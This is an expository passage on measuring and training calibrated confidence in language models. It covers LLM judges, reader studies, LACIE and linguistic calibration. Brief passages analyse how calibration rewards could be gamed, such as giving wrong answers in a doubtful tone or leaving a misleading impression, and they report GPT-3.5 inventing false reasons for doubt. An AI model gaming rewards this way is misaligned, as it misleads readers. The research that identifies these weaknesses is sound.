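Most of these tests require judging whether an answer is right. A language model with an answer key can judge short answers almost as a person would. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), a model and a person agreed on 97% of 336 trivia questions.

Agreement is lower on the individual claims in a longer text. Srey and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna split biographies into claims and mark each one correct, incorrect or uncertain. Two of the researchers, who had web access, then checked the claims from eight biographies in each of three languages.

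| Language | Claims | The two people agreed | The judge agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 88.1% | 75.7% |
| German | 71 | 88.7% | 85.9% |
| Hindi | 71 | 100% | 83.1% |

The two people didn't speak German or Hindi, so they read the claims in those languages in machine translation. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what would happen by chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.73 between the two people in English and 0.53 between the judge and people.

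The English figures allow a rough estimate of who was wrong. Treat every claim as simply true or false, and suppose that each person errs on a share $e$ of the claims, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so

$$2e(1-e) = 0.119$$

which gives an $e$ of about 6%. A perfect judge would then agree with each person about 94% of the time. To bring agreement down to 75.7%, the judge would have to be wrong on about 21% of the claims. On these assumptions most of the disagreement is the judge's fault. But if the two people made the same mistakes, for instance by relying on the same web page, the calculation blames the judge for some of their errors. The sample is also small, and the judge could answer "uncertain", which the calculation ignores.

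LLM judges agree less with human markers in languages with less training text. Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained judges to mark *TruthfulQA* answers, and the best had a kappa with human markers of 0.74 in English and 0.60 in Basque. An older judge's kappa was 0.71 in English but only 0.20 in Basque. A score from an LLM judge therefore needs to be checked again against human markers whenever the language or the type of text changes.

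Kanaan and colleagues had four models write narratives meant to mislead, then used GPT-4o-mini to select those it rated as credible and likely to be shared. Human raters found the selected texts only slightly more trustworthy than the rejected ones, by 0.287 points on a five-point scale. Although the narratives were meant to mislead, two annotators who examined 150 of the selected texts classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false.

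The two annotators agreed poorly on the exact category of the texts they both read (a kappa of 0.15). All their disagreements were about whether a text was true or unverifiable. That may depend on how long a person searches, so a model isn't necessarily wrong when it calls a claim true and a rater calls it unverifiable.

The rater can also be wrong. Many people believe that chameleons change colour to blend into any background, which *TruthfulQA* counts as a misconception. A rater who believes this would reject the correct answer, which is that chameleons change colour to regulate their temperature or protect their territory. Other answers go out of date, such as those about what American law forbids people to do to a flag. A disagreement between a rater and a label is therefore only a reason to look for further evidence.

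### How people read a model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues measured what readers believe after reading a model's answer. Their study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* according to UC Irvine (2025), involved 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to the answer options. For trivia questions, the researchers instead asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

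The researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. In the first experiment, people read the models' usual explanations.

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's own confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

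The models had useful information about which of their answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions probably made this overestimate larger, because people who are used to a model doing well would not expect it to fail half the time. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

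In the second experiment, other participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by long reasons, short reasons or none. They understood the phrases and adjusted their estimates to match. They also trusted longer explanations more, but the length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the statement of confidence alone.

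Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's own confidence. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers, though the model's own confidence still did better on both measures. Because these cases were selected from existing data, the study doesn't show that readers would react the same way to a model that always chose the matching phrase.

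Even with matching phrases, people did not answer more questions correctly. Most didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Readers who don't understand the subject can respond to an honest "I am not sure" by looking elsewhere or waiting, but it doesn't help them find the right answer on their own.

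Prompting a model to sound unsure can lead it to give false reasons for doubt. When asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it said the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In some other cases, the instruction produced a suitable level of confidence.

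### LACIE: training with a simulated listener

A developer who wants readers to believe the right things can include a reader in the training. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did this in *LACIE*, using a second language model as the listener. They count tone and detail, as well as explicit phrases, as expressions of confidence. For example, a model may claim to remember seeing a film in the cinema, which makes its answer sound better informed than it is.

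The procedure has four steps:

1. A model, the speaker, writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. An answer key shows which are right.
2. The researchers remove the answer itself from the text, so that the listener has to rely on how the speaker puts it.
3. The listener estimates how acceptable the answer is, and accepts it if the estimate exceeds a threshold.
4. The speaker trains on pairs of its own answers with DPO, as in Tian and colleagues' work on factuality.

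The ranking puts right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects in joint first place, followed by right answers that it rejects and, last, wrong answers that it accepts. Without the answer key, the method could reward only acceptance, so it would be training on imitated approval.

In the human study, five people accepted or rejected trivia answers from Mistral-7B before and after this training. The researchers left out questions whose answers people already knew.

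| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged | 79 | 78 |
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about the same number of right ones. The model was right 37 times in both groups, so it had become better at indicating when its answers were doubtful rather than learning more trivia. The study is small, but the fall in accepted errors is statistically significant.

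Part of the change came from abstention. In a larger test, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 1% to 25%, although none of its training examples contained a refusal. Training on correctness alone raised the simulated listener's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.74 for LACIE. On *TruthfulQA*, which was not used in training, truthfulness rose from 27% to 55% while informativeness fell from 99% to 90%.

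The ranking has the same weakness as using the Brier score as the only reward. A wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks as high as a right one that it accepts, so a speaker could in principle do well by giving wrong answers in a doubtful tone. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed about the same, but their training was short and used a fixed set of answers, so the speaker would have had little opportunity to learn this strategy.

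### Linguistic calibration: rewarding the reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, define a model as linguistically calibrated for a given reader if its text lets that reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. A doctor who reads a model's case report might put 60% on one diagnosis and 40% on another. The report is calibrated, whatever its wording, if such forecasts come true at the stated rates.

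Training Llama 2 7B this way took two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same subject, and Claude 2 merged them into one that stated each claim with confidence matching how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the summary would give those figures. The model then learned to write such summaries directly. Like the first stage of EliCal, this stage needs no truth labels but teaches the model only how consistent its outputs are.

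The second stage used reinforcement learning and truth labels. The model wrote a paragraph $z$ on the topic of a trivia question $x$ with the known answer $y$. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to give each possible answer a probability, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one:

$$R = \ln f(x,z)_y$$

Suppose the model's information supports answer A at 60% and answer B at 40%. A paragraph that leads the reader to those probabilities gets an average reward of −0.67. One that states A so firmly that the reader puts 98% on A and 2% on B gets −1.58. Log-loss rewards for a single stated confidence can favor deliberately wrong answers, but this reward doesn't, because a paragraph that leaves out the right answer gives the reader no reason to put any probability on it.

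The human evaluation used trivia questions, and Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew. Readers' forecasts were significantly better calibrated than those of readers given answers from a version of Llama 2 trained by reinforcement learning for correctness alone, and at least about as accurate. The forecasts also covered a wide range of probabilities, so the model had not simply led readers to forecast its average accuracy every time. The improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions, but those tests used simulated readers.

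It also carried over to 500 short biographies, a task the model had not trained on, where a language model checked each claim against Wikipedia. One biography shows the method's limits. The model wrote that it was uncertain whether Rory Byrne, a South African designer of Formula One cars, was born in Ireland or Scotland. This is better than a confident error, but it still leaves the reader with two wrong possibilities. Band and colleagues also note that their models tended to make less precise claims, which raises the accuracy score because such claims are easier to get right.

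Their simulated reader was a fairly safe substitute for human readers because extracting a stated probability from a paragraph is easy, and they found that simulated and human forecasts agreed closely. It would be a riskier substitute for readers like Steyvers's participants, who were swayed by length and were not told to treat the text as their only evidence about a number.

Later calibration rewards, including RLCR in 2025 and CREDO in 2026, score the probability attached to an answer without involving a reader. This makes training simpler and results easier to compare. But it doesn't reward a model for the overall impression a long answer gives, so in the cold remedy example, a model could earn full marks for a true sentence and a well-chosen probability of 99%.
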